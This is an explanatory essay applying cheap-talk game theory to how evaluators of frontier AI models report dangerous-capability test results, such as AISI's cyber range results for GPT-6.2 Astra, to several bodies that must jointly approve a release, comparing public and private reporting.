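# Public or private reporting of dangerous-capability evaluations to several bodies that must all approve a frontier model's release

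## The decision, the people in it, and what "public" and "private" mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give someone serious help with a harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could cause such harm on its own. Governments, private firms and AI developers run these tests mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes every model no more than a year behind the best systems, while *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes only the most capable of the large general-purpose models.

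Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. If several bodies must each agree, the evaluator who ran the test can either give them all the same report or brief each one separately. The choice matters because the bodies often cannot check what the evaluator tells them. They have to ask why the evaluator wrote the report that way, and the answer can depend on who else is reading it.

### One test, and what it leaves undecided

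AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to find out whether AI models could break into it without human help. The security firm SpecterOps also worked on it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. There was little past experience to compare this with, because AISI had reported the first success on its earlier, weakly defended network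 only in April (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI, 2026).

These numbers are clear, but they are not enough to decide whether to release the model. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. Constantin also reports that the setup was misconfigured.

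A release decision requires judging both the model's capability and its safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

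A second tester could in principle repeat the results behind the conclusion about capability, such as a working chain of exploits that escapes from a browser and runs commands on the underlying computer. The conclusion about safeguards depends more on judgment. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no test result can show whether 91.5% is enough. Someone who summarizes evidence like this for people with a vote is partly reporting and partly advising, and the people voting will find the advice harder to check.

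The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the test and reports the findings. AISI, a government evaluator, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Private firms can also be evaluators. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in the firm's own test suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. OpenAI tested Astra too, so at least three evaluators with different sources of funding examined the same model.

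### Who has to agree

An approving body is any board, agency or auditor whose consent is required for the release. Inside the company, it may be the board of directors or the board's safety committee. Outside the company, a law could let a government agency refuse a release, as medicines regulators can refuse a new drug. An outside auditor could also be an approving body. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors as private organisations, for-profit and non-profit, that get deep and secure access to a developer's non-public information, verify its safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. An auditor's bad opinion stops a release only if a law or a contract makes the release depend on it. An auditor may also run its own tests, which makes it an evaluator too. It then knows those results first-hand, but the other bodies still rely on what it tells them.

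Under joint sign-off, a model can be released only if every approving body approves, so each has a veto. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026), an economic theory paper about group decisions, describes a family of rules in which a project goes ahead if at least *k* of *n* voters accept it. Joint sign-off is the case *k* = *n*. With a board, an agency and an auditor, *n* is 3, so joint sign-off takes all three votes and majority approval takes two.

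Under joint sign-off, an evaluator who wants the release has to convince all three bodies, including the most sceptical. Under majority approval, the evaluator could give up on that body and convince only the other two.

Consultation is weaker than either, because a body that is only consulted can be overruled. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, since the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary. So the board, unlike the advisory group, has something close to a veto. These details may already be out of date, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework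 in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Today's arrangements only approximate joint sign-off. Usually the developer's own leadership decides whether to release a model, while outside agencies and auditors test, advise or receive information without a formal veto.

### Three things that "public" can mean

Suppose an evaluator has written a forty-page report and has to get it to a board, an agency and an auditor.

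The evaluator could call all three bodies into one room and hand out copies of the report. Each body then has the report and knows that the others have it. Each also knows that the others know this, and so on without end. Economists call this common knowledge. A report delivered this way is a public message even if nobody outside the room sees it, so a classified briefing can be public in this sense.

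The evaluator could instead post the same forty pages in three separate envelopes. The agency can't tell that the copies are identical; the board's copy might have a different summary or leave out the chapter on failed safeguards. Each copy is therefore a private message, meaning a report to one approving body whose content the others do not see. This follows from the model used by Du and colleagues, in which public messaging requires the sender to give everyone the same message, whatever the findings are and even if the sender departs from what everyone expects. Private messaging lifts that requirement but still allows identical messages, so the distinction depends on whether the evaluator *could* have written something different to another body.

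In practice, the difference between public and private reporting can be small. A private report becomes more like a public one if its cover page lists all the recipients and they can trust the list, and more so if they can compare their copies.

An evaluator can also publish its findings to the world at large. If it publishes the full report before anyone votes, the approving bodies get a public message as a by-product, but the published version is often shorter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while outsiders may get a summary or a redacted version. Publication can also come too late to affect the vote. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Anyone who knew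 of AISI's findings when deciding on the launch must therefore have learned them another way.

The theory concerns what the evaluator tells the approving bodies. It compares a public message, which all the bodies share and know that they share, with private messages, which the evaluator can vary from one body to the next. Whether the rest of the world should read the report is a separate question, and a person could sensibly favor public reporting in one sense but not the other.

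### The vocabulary of the theory

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its literature on advice has its own names for the parties: the evaluator is the "sender" or "principal", and the approving bodies are "receivers" or "agents". (These agents are people or institutions and have nothing to do with AI agents.)

Here, the *state* is how harmful or beneficial the model would be if the developer released it with its safeguards. Nobody can observe it directly. Du and colleagues represent the state by a random number θ between −1 and 1, and everyone knows in advance how likely the different values are. If the release goes ahead, each party gains or loses an amount that depends on θ; if it does not, everyone gets zero. The parties may disagree about which states are good. For example, an evaluator might gain from a release at a value of θ where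 the agency would lose. The evaluator's *bias* is the gap between what it wants and what an approving body would want if it knew the same facts.

A test gives the evaluator some evidence about the state, and the *message* is what the evaluator then reports. In Du and colleagues' model, everyone can see which test the principal has chosen, but only the principal sees the result, and nothing obliges the principal to report it truthfully. Theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, bind nobody and cannot be checked. The principal also decides whether to propose the project. For AI models, these two roles are often separate, since the developer proposes the release and somebody else may run the test.

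Each approving body starts with a *belief*, a set of probabilities for the possible states, and revises it when the message arrives. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. Suppose the agency thinks at first that there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose also that the test always gives the right answer, and that the evaluator writes "safe" every time the model is safe but also half the time when it is dangerous. The agency reads "safe". A dangerous model with a "safe" report has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a safe model with a "safe" report has a probability of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. So the chance that the model is dangerous, now that the report has come in, is

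0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The figure would fall to zero if the evaluator never lied, and would stay at 20% if the evaluator wrote "safe" whatever the test showed. The evaluator writes "safe" in all three cases, so what the agency should conclude depends on what the evaluator would have written if the test had found a dangerous capability.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of habits and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what the others do, and in which beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose the same agency approves only if the chance of danger is 15% or less, and the evaluator wants the release in every case. Honest reporting is then not an equilibrium, because the agency would believe the word "safe" and an evaluator with a bad result would gain by writing it. Lying about half of the bad results isn't one either. A "safe" report would put the chance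 of danger at 11%, so the agency would still approve, and the evaluator would gain by lying every time. If the evaluator lies every time, the agency's estimate stays at 20% and it refuses whatever the report contains. Neither side can then do better by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium. Theorists call it "babbling" because the message carries no information and the listener is right to ignore it. Du and colleagues note that a babbling equilibrium always exists, with public messages and with private ones. The interesting question is whether a better equilibrium also exists.

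### Tailoring against credibility

An evaluator who reports to several bodies, each with a veto, can send them a public message or private ones. Du and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between flexibility and credibility, an idea they credit to the economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989).

Flexibility lets an evaluator tailor its report to each body. Some tailoring is innocent, since an auditor can use technical detail that would overwhelm a company director, and an agency may be cleared to read material that the auditor is not allowed to see. But the evaluator can also use this freedom to tell each body whatever is most likely to win its vote.

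Suppose the agency will approve the release only if the safeguards are strict, and the board only if they barely affect paying customers. In private reports, the evaluator can tell the agency that the safeguards are strict and tell the board that customers will hardly notice them. Both bodies know the evaluator can do this, so neither learns much from these assurances. In a shared report, the evaluator must give both bodies the same account. Saying that the safeguards are strict now makes the board less likely to approve, so the agency has more reason to believe it.

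When every body must approve the release, the evaluator gains nothing from a sentence that persuades the agency but loses the board's vote. It is therefore unclear whether the extra credibility of a shared report still helps, or whether private tailoring would survive the suspicion it invites. Du and colleagues prove that, under any such voting rule, public messages serve the sender at least as well as private ones. The two may do equally well, and the result concerns only the sender's interest, which may differ from the interests of the approving bodies and of anyone who has to live with the model after its release.

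## What an unverifiable report can tell one approving body

This section sets aside the board and the auditor and considers one evaluator reporting to one agency that cannot check the report. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, gives the standard answer to how much the agency can learn. It was already known that an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants can tell the truth, and that one who wants the exact opposite will not be believed. Crawford and Sobel worked out what happens when the two sides agree on some things and not on others.

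### The model

Let the danger level of an AI model be a number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely before the test. The evaluator learns the exact value from the test and sends a message. The agency then chooses how strict the safeguards must be, with strictness *s* also between 0 and 1.

The agency wants the strictness of the safeguards to match the danger, so its loss is (*s* − *x*)². Safeguards that are too weak allow harm, and ones that are too strict make a useful product worse. Because the difference is squared, a large mismatch is much worse than a small one. The evaluator's loss is (*s* − (*x* − *b*))², so it wants safeguards milder by *b* than the agency would choose if it knew *x*, perhaps because the developer pays the evaluator's fees. Both sides know the size of this bias, *b*.

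With a loss of this kind, the agency's best choice is always its average estimate of *x*. If it learns nothing, it sets the strictness at 0.5.

The evaluator has a reason to understate the danger, but only slightly. Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the test shows a danger of 0.8. The evaluator then wants a strictness of 0.7, but it would rather have the 0.8 that a truthful report would bring than 0.2. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the value of unverifiable advice similarly. Sending a message does the speaker no direct harm, but the listener acts on it, and a badly misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

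### Why exact figures fail and ranges survive

If the agency believed every figure, an evaluator that found 0.8 would report 0.7 and get the safeguards it wanted. The agency knows the bias, so it could add 0.1 to each figure, but the evaluator would then report 0.6. The evaluator can offset any correction the agency makes, so exact reporting is not an equilibrium.

An unverifiable report can still be informative because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a statement can be meaningful without being precise. If the agency has only a few possible reactions, every lie open to the evaluator may change the agency's reaction more than the evaluator wants, leaving the evaluator no reason to lie.

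Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, gives a short proof that only ranges survive. Take any equilibrium in which the agency sometimes chooses a strictness *s*₁ and sometimes a higher one, *s*₂. The evaluator prefers whichever is closer to *x* − *b*. It is indifferent when *x* − *b* lies exactly halfway between them, which happens at the danger level

*x*\* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 + *b*.

Below *x*\* the evaluator prefers *s*₁, and above it *s*₂. So the evaluator sends a message that leads to *s*₂ only if it found a danger of at least *x*\*, and one that leads to *s*₁ only if it found *x*\* or less. The same holds for every pair of responses. The danger scale therefore splits into ranges that do not overlap, and the agency learns only which range *x* is in. This is the central theorem of Crawford and Sobel's paper. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021)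 corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

The number of ranges must also be finite. The agency sets *s*₂ at its average estimate of dangers that are all at or above *x*\*, so *s*₂ is at least *x*\*. Putting this into the formula shows that *s*₂ exceeds *s*₁ by at least 2*b*, and only a finite number of responses that far apart fit between 0 and 1.

All of this depends on the danger varying smoothly. Wolitzky also considers a case with just four possible values, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The smallest possible lie is then 1/4, and an evaluator with a bias below 1/8 does better by telling the truth, because the lie would overshoot by more than the truth falls short. With a bias of 3/16, the evaluator does better by lying. For any given bias, exact reporting eventually fails as the steps get smaller.

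### How many ranges

The agency responds to each range with its midpoint, and at each boundary the evaluator must be indifferent between the responses on either side. Write *x*ₙ for the boundaries, counted from the bottom. The indifference condition then simplifies to

*x*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ = (*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁) − 4*b*,

so each range is shorter by 4*b* than the one below it. If the top range has length *L*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1, and *L* must be positive, so *N* ranges are possible only if

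2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The largest whole number that satisfies this condition is the largest number of ranges that the evaluator can credibly report. Two ranges require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. Once the bias reaches 1/4, a single range covers the whole scale and the report is uninformative. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) uses the same cut-off when it extends the model to two listeners.

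| Bias *b* | Most detailed credible report | Agency's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–0.84, 0.84–0.96, 0.96–1 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0–0.53, 0.53–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0–0.70, 0.70–1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0.083 |

The ranges are narrowest at the dangerous end. An evaluator that favors mild safeguards is more believable when it reports bad news, so it can report bad news more precisely. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk* that company managers in this model likewise give investors more precise information when the company is doing badly.

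### A bias of 0.1

With *b* = 0.1, the condition allows two ranges, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, but not three, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The lower range must be 0.4 longer than the upper one, so the ranges are 0 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 1. The agency sets strictness at 0.35 after a "lower" report and 0.85 after a "higher" one.

An evaluator that finds a danger of exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it does not care which report it sends. If it finds a danger of 0.65, it wants a strictness of 0.55 and prefers the "lower" report. If it finds a danger of 0.75, it wants a strictness of 0.65 and prefers the "higher" report. In the last two cases, the report it prefers is the accurate one.

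The agency can't move the boundary to a more convenient place. Suppose it asks whether the danger is above or below 0.5, and plans to respond with 0.75 or 0.25. The evaluator will answer "below" for any danger up to 0.6. Once the agency notices, it will change its responses to 0.8 and 0.3, and the evaluator will then answer "below" for any danger up to 0.65. The next adjustment moves the boundary to 0.675, and the steps keep shrinking as it approaches 0.7. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of mutual adjustment leads to a single equilibrium if strategies are monotonic and a standard regularity condition holds, and uses the result to argue that informative talk should be expected.

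Both sides gain from the two-range report. The agency's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing. The evaluator's expected loss is always higher than the agency's by *b*², here 0.01, so it falls from 0.093 to 0.041. The evaluator's bias does not make safeguards milder on average. The agency chooses 0.35 seven times out of ten and 0.85 three times out of ten, which averages 0.5, the same as with full information or none. If the evaluator could commit to reporting the exact figure and the agency could trust it, the evaluator's loss would be only 0.01, but cheap talk does not allow such a commitment.

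These limits apply to a single message that always arrives intact. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through a mirror image of this example, in which an adviser wants a higher number, and replaces one message in 126 with a random one. For the evaluator and the agency, the same noise makes three ranges credible, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.96. The agency now reacts a little more mildly to the most alarming message, because it might have arrived by mistake, so the evaluator becomes willing to send it. The agency's expected loss falls only slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200, but Blume and colleagues also find that noise can make some communication possible for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where a perfectly reliable message would be worthless.

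### Approve or refuse

Under joint sign-off each body gives a yes or a no, so the later sections use a simpler version of the model. The danger level *x* is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agency approves the release, it gains 0.3 − *x* and the evaluator gains *t* − *x*; if it refuses, both get zero. An agency that knew *x* would approve whenever it was below 0.3, while the evaluator wants approval whenever *x* is below its own threshold, *t*.

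Suppose *t* is higher than 0.3. The two then agree about very safe and very dangerous models but disagree about those in between. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, calls cases of disagreement "disagreement states". Without advice, the agency expects a danger of 0.5 and therefore a loss of 0.2 from release, so it refuses.

The evaluator recommends release when the danger is below *t*. The agency then knows that the danger lies between 0 and *t*, and expects *t*/2. Its expected gain from approving is 0.3 − *t*/2, so it follows the advice only if *t* is at most 0.6. (At exactly 0.6 it is indifferent, and we assume it approves.) If the evaluator recommends against release, the agency expects a danger of more than 0.5 and refuses.

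When *t* = 0.5, a recommendation to release implies an expected danger of 0.25, so the agency approves and gains 0.05 on average. In two out of five of these approvals, the danger is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the agency would have refused had it known. It accepts these mistakes because it can't tell them apart from the good approvals, and refusing everything would be worse.

At *t* = 0.7 the same recommendation means an expected danger of 0.35, so the agency refuses, even when the danger is really 0.05 and both sides would want the release. Adding "this one is very safe, well below 0.3" would not help, because if the agency approved on the basis of those words, the evaluator would also gain by writing them when the danger was 0.6. More detail fails for the same reason, since the evaluator will use any wording that wins approval whenever it wants approval.

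An evaluator with *t* of 1 or more wants the release whatever it finds, so it cannot persuade the agency, as Feddersen and Gradwohl explain in *Decentralized Advice*.

A strict evaluator does not have this problem. If *t* is 0.1, the agency approves every model that the evaluator recommends and refuses the acceptable ones between 0.1 and 0.3. Its expected gain, counting refusals as zero, is *t*(0.3 − *t*/2), which is 0.025 for both *t* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.5. So an evaluator that is too strict by 0.2 reduces the agency's expected gain as much as one that is too lenient by 0.2, but only an evaluator that is too lenient can be so far off that the agency ignores its recommendations.

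The limit of 0.6 depends on what the agency believes before it hears from the evaluator. Smith has a similar example in which the listener acts if the expected value is above 1/2, and advice is useful unless the adviser wants the same decision in every case. Smith's listener starts out exactly undecided, so any honest hint can determine the decision, whereas the agency here starts out opposed to release and the evaluator has to overcome that. If low danger levels were more likely to begin with, the agency could follow an evaluator with a higher *t*.

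### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

Both versions also have a babbling equilibrium, even if the evaluator has no bias, because an evaluator whose report will be ignored gains nothing by making it informative. In this equilibrium, the agency always sets a strictness of 0.5 in the first version and always refuses in the second.

Farrell and Rabin call the uninformative equilibrium, in which the agency ignores reports, absurd when the two sides want the same thing. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky describes a more formal test, which Sobel and two co-authors proposed in 2008. An equilibrium fails the test if the sender with the least flattering news would prefer to reveal what it had found, if it could prove it. With a bias of 0.1, an evaluator that finds a danger of 1 wants a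 strictness of 0.9. If the agency ignores reports, the evaluator gets 0.5, so it would rather prove the danger and get 1. In the two-range equilibrium it gets 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than 1 is, so it has no reason to reveal more. The test therefore rules out the uninformative equilibrium and keeps the two-range one.

People may not reach any equilibrium, though. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) reviews experiments in which people reach equilibrium by learning from clear precedents, but rarely by reasoning alone in new situations. An agency judging its first few frontier models has few precedents, so it might take "below 0.5" literally while the evaluator is already stretching it to 0.6. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory implies. The cut-offs of 1/4 and 0.6 are therefore poor forecasts of what a real agency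 would believe. The broader result, that advice carries less information as the bias grows, seems much safer to rely on.

### Which parts of a real report are cheap talk

An overall judgement such as "the safeguards are adequate for release", or a statement that the evaluator is "fairly confident", is close to pure cheap talk because an evaluator could write it after almost any results. Smith gives the business example of a manager who reports that a project is going well but gives no details. Crawford suggests reading such a statement to mean that the sender prefers the reaction it expects from these words to any other reaction it could get.

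Claims about how hard the testers tried are less obvious, and they may matter more. For example, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved none of its "Elite" challenges. That could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. The agency can ask how many hours the testers spent, but it can't easily tell whether they spent them well. A success is much less ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on AISI's simulated network show what it could do under those conditions, however hard the testers had tried.

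Logs, transcripts and working exploits are not cheap talk if the agency can inspect or rerun them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models of cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. One sentence in a report can contain both a verifiable claim and cheap talk, such as a refusal rate and the judgment that it is adequate.

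An evaluator may face some risk even for misstating an opinion. Smith doubts that companies can distort their public statements without consequence, because investors may sue, and an evaluator caught lying could likewise lose clients or end up in court. But proving that "adequate" was a lie is much harder than proving that someone changed a number.

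## Reporting to two bodies that each make their own decision

An evaluator that reports to two bodies has to weigh both reactions, because a claim that helps it with one may hurt it with the other. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes the simplest case, in which each listener makes its own decision and is unaffected by what the other decides.

Suppose the agency sets either mild or strict conditions for a release, and the board decides whether to pay the evaluator for another round of tests. The model is either safe or dangerous. The agency wants mild conditions for a safe model and strict ones for a dangerous model, and the board wants more tests only if the model is dangerous. The evaluator knows whether the model is safe, but neither body can check.

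### The conditions for honesty

The evaluator's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two decisions. Farrell and Gibbons set each of these to zero when the body makes the wrong decision for the true state. This doesn't affect the analysis, because what the evaluator wants to report depends only on the difference in payoff between the right decision and the wrong one.

Let *v*₁ be the evaluator's payoff when the agency correctly sets mild conditions for a safe model, and *v*₂ its payoff when the agency correctly sets strict conditions for a dangerous one. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be its payoffs from the board's correct decisions in the same two states. Any of these numbers can be negative. If *v*₂ is −1, for example, the evaluator would rather the agency set mild conditions for a dangerous model.

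Now take a private report to the agency, and suppose that the agency believes it. If the model is safe, the truth brings the evaluator *v*₁ and a lie brings zero. If the model is dangerous, the truth brings *v*₂ and a lie again brings zero. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium if

*v*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ ≥ 0,

and it fails if either number is negative. The same goes for the board, with *w*₁ and *w*₂.

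In public, one statement reaches both bodies. The truth about a safe model brings *v*₁ + *w*₁, and a lie brings zero from each body, so the conditions become

*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

If all four numbers are at least zero, so are the two sums. Therefore, an evaluator that would be honest with each body in private would also be honest with both in public. The reverse is not always true, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative.

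### Five cases

Suppose the developer dislikes strict conditions, and the evaluator wants to please the developer but also wants the fee for more tests. Let the evaluator's payoffs be (3, −1) with the agency and (−1, 3) with the board, where the first number in each pair is the payoff in the safe state.

If the evaluator reported privately to the agency, it would call every model safe, because telling the truth about a dangerous one would lower its payoff by 1. If it reported privately to the board, it would call every model dangerous, because telling the truth about a safe one would lose it the fee. Both bodies can work this out, so neither learns anything from a private report. When the report is public, the evaluator's gains from telling the truth add up to 3 − 1 = 2 for a safe model and −1 + 3 = 2 for a dangerous one. It could still win the fee by calling a safe model dangerous, but it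 would lose more through the agency's needless restrictions than it gained from the board, so it tells the truth and both bodies can believe it.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants rating agencies to think it is rich, so that it gets a high credit rating, and its union to think it is poor, so that wage demands stay low. A public statement about its profits may be credible because overstating them would encourage higher wage demands and understating them would hurt its credit rating.

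Public reporting can also make an evaluator lie when it would have told the truth in private. Suppose the payoffs are (1, 1) with the agency and (−2, 1) with the board. The evaluator has no reason to deceive the agency, and would tell it the truth in private. But it also cares a good deal about the fee. If the model is safe, a truthful public report brings 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the zero it gets from a lie. It would therefore publicly call the model dangerous, and the agency would lose a report it could have trusted in private, an effect known as subversion. Similarly, someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate is going to read it.

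The outcome depends on both the signs and the sizes of the payoffs. If honesty with the agency were worth 3 in each state instead of 1, the sums would be 1 and 4, and the agency's presence would make the evaluator honest with the board too. The table gives an example of each of the five cases.

| Case | Payoffs with agency | Payoffs with board | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
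| Full communication | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−2, 1) | (1, 4) | agency | yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | neither | yes |
| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | agency | no |
| No communication | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−3, 2) | neither | no |

In the table, whenever the evaluator can be honest with each body in private, it can also be honest with both in public. This is partly because there are only two states. With three, an evaluator can tell a body part of the truth. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that an evaluator might then be able to tell each body something useful in private but nothing credible to both together. In one of McLean's examples, a person seeks money from two sponsors who share the general aim but hold opposite views on how to carry it out. Goltsman and Pavlov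 add that this "mutual subversion" can also arise when the sender can prove some of its statements.

McLean also looks at three listeners, where honest reporting may require all three. Suppose that honesty about a safe model lowers the evaluator's payoff from the board by 3 but raises its payoffs from the agency and the auditor by 2 each. If the evaluator reports to the board and only one of the other two, honesty lowers its total payoff by 1, so it lies. Adding the third listener means that honesty raises the total by 1, so the evaluator tells the truth.

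### When the evaluator would rather reveal nothing

In this model, the listeners always gain from an honest report. When the only listener is one agency, the evaluator gains too, because if the agency believes the evaluator, the evaluator can bring about either of the agency's two decisions, including the one the agency would have made without a report.

That argument can fail with two listeners. Suppose the payoffs are again (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and that without any news the agency would set mild conditions and the board would pay for more tests, the two decisions the evaluator likes best. If the model is safe, silence brings the evaluator 3 from the agency and nothing from the board, which wrongly pays for tests. If the model is dangerous, silence brings it nothing from the agency and 3 from the board. The evaluator gets 3 either way, but an honest public report would bring it only 2.

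In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay while they have a fair chance of getting it, so a boss who wants to keep both does better not to reveal who is ahead. Withholding the information helps only if the listeners would act on opposite assumptions without it. If both bodies would act as though the model were dangerous, or both as though it were safe, the evaluator does at least as well by telling the truth whenever they would believe it.

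It therefore matters who chooses between a public and a private meeting. Under mutual discipline, Farrell and Gibbons expect that a sender who could gain from silence might refuse to speak in public and offer private statements instead, which would necessarily be meaningless. An evaluator that wants to brief each body separately may be in that position, but it may also have a good reason, such as secrecy. Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer from being offered a private meeting. McLean finds that the choice of meeting can itself reveal information, and that a sender with three or more possible findings can sometimes do better by basing that choice on what it found.

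### From two states to a scale of danger

In the honest and silent equilibria above, the bodies learn either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov allow for partial information by adding a second listener to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the danger *x* can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Let the agency choose a strictness *s*₁ and the board a testing budget *s*₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each body wants its number to match the danger. The evaluator wants the agency's number to be lower than the danger by *b*₁ and the board's to be lower by *b*₂, and a negative bias means that it wants the number to be higher. Its loss is

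(*s*₁ − *x* + *b*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *x* + *b*₂)².

Goltsman and Pavlov instead give the sender a single ideal and the listeners different ideals, but the equations are the same.

With private messages, the agency and the board each choose a number based only on what the evaluator tells them separately. The evaluator can therefore minimize each square separately, and it communicates with each body as it would if the other did not exist. A body learns nothing if its bias is 1/4 or more in either direction.

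With a public message, both bodies read the same words and reach the same estimate of the danger, so they choose the same number, *s*. Write *b̄* for the average of the two biases. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives

(*s* − *x* + *b*₁)² + (*s* − *x* + *b*₂)² = 2(*s* − *x* + *b̄*)² + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)²/2.

The last term is the same whatever the evaluator writes, so it doesn't affect the evaluator's choice. The rest is twice the loss of an evaluator that reports to one body with a bias of *b̄*. The possible ranges in a public report are therefore exactly those possible in a report to that one imaginary body.

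Suppose the bias is +0.30 with the agency and −0.26 with the board. Both exceed 1/4 in absolute value, so neither body learns anything from a private report. The average bias is 0.02, so a public report can use five ranges, with boundaries at 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96. This reduces each body's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.007.

At a boundary, the evaluator must be indifferent between reporting the range below and the range above. The boundary at a danger of 0.64 meets this condition. There, the evaluator would like the agency to choose 0.34 and the board to choose 0.90. If it reports the range below, both choose 0.50, which is 0.16 too high for the agency and 0.40 too low for the board. If it reports the range above, both choose 0.74, which is 0.40 too high for the agency and 0.16 too low for the board. The evaluator's loss is the same in both cases.

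The same ranges would not remain credible if the evaluator reported to each body privately. Suppose the danger is 0.60 and both bodies trust the evaluator. It would want the agency to choose 0.30 and the board to choose 0.86, so it would report the lowest range to the agency and the second highest to the board. Both bodies would soon stop trusting its reports.

The evaluator also gains from the public report, with its expected loss falling from 0.324 to 0.171. Nearly all of the remaining loss arises because the evaluator wants different decisions from those the bodies would make with full information. If the biases were equal and opposite, such as +0.30 and −0.30, their average would be zero and the evaluator could credibly report the exact figure, however large the biases were.

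I doubt the biases of a real agency and a real board would cancel so neatly. The simple average applies when the evaluator cares equally about the two decisions. If it cares twice as much about the agency's, the weighted average matters instead, which is 2/3 × 0.30 − 1/3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.11. The evaluator can then report only two ranges, with a boundary at about 0.73. If more than about 91% of the weight is on the agency, a public report conveys no information. The bodies also have to know the biases and the weights, or they cannot tell how much to believe. In a 2008 working paper, Goltsman and Pavlov note that the weighted average also works for more than two listeners, so adding an auditor could move the average bias closer to zero or further from it.

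### When private messages do better

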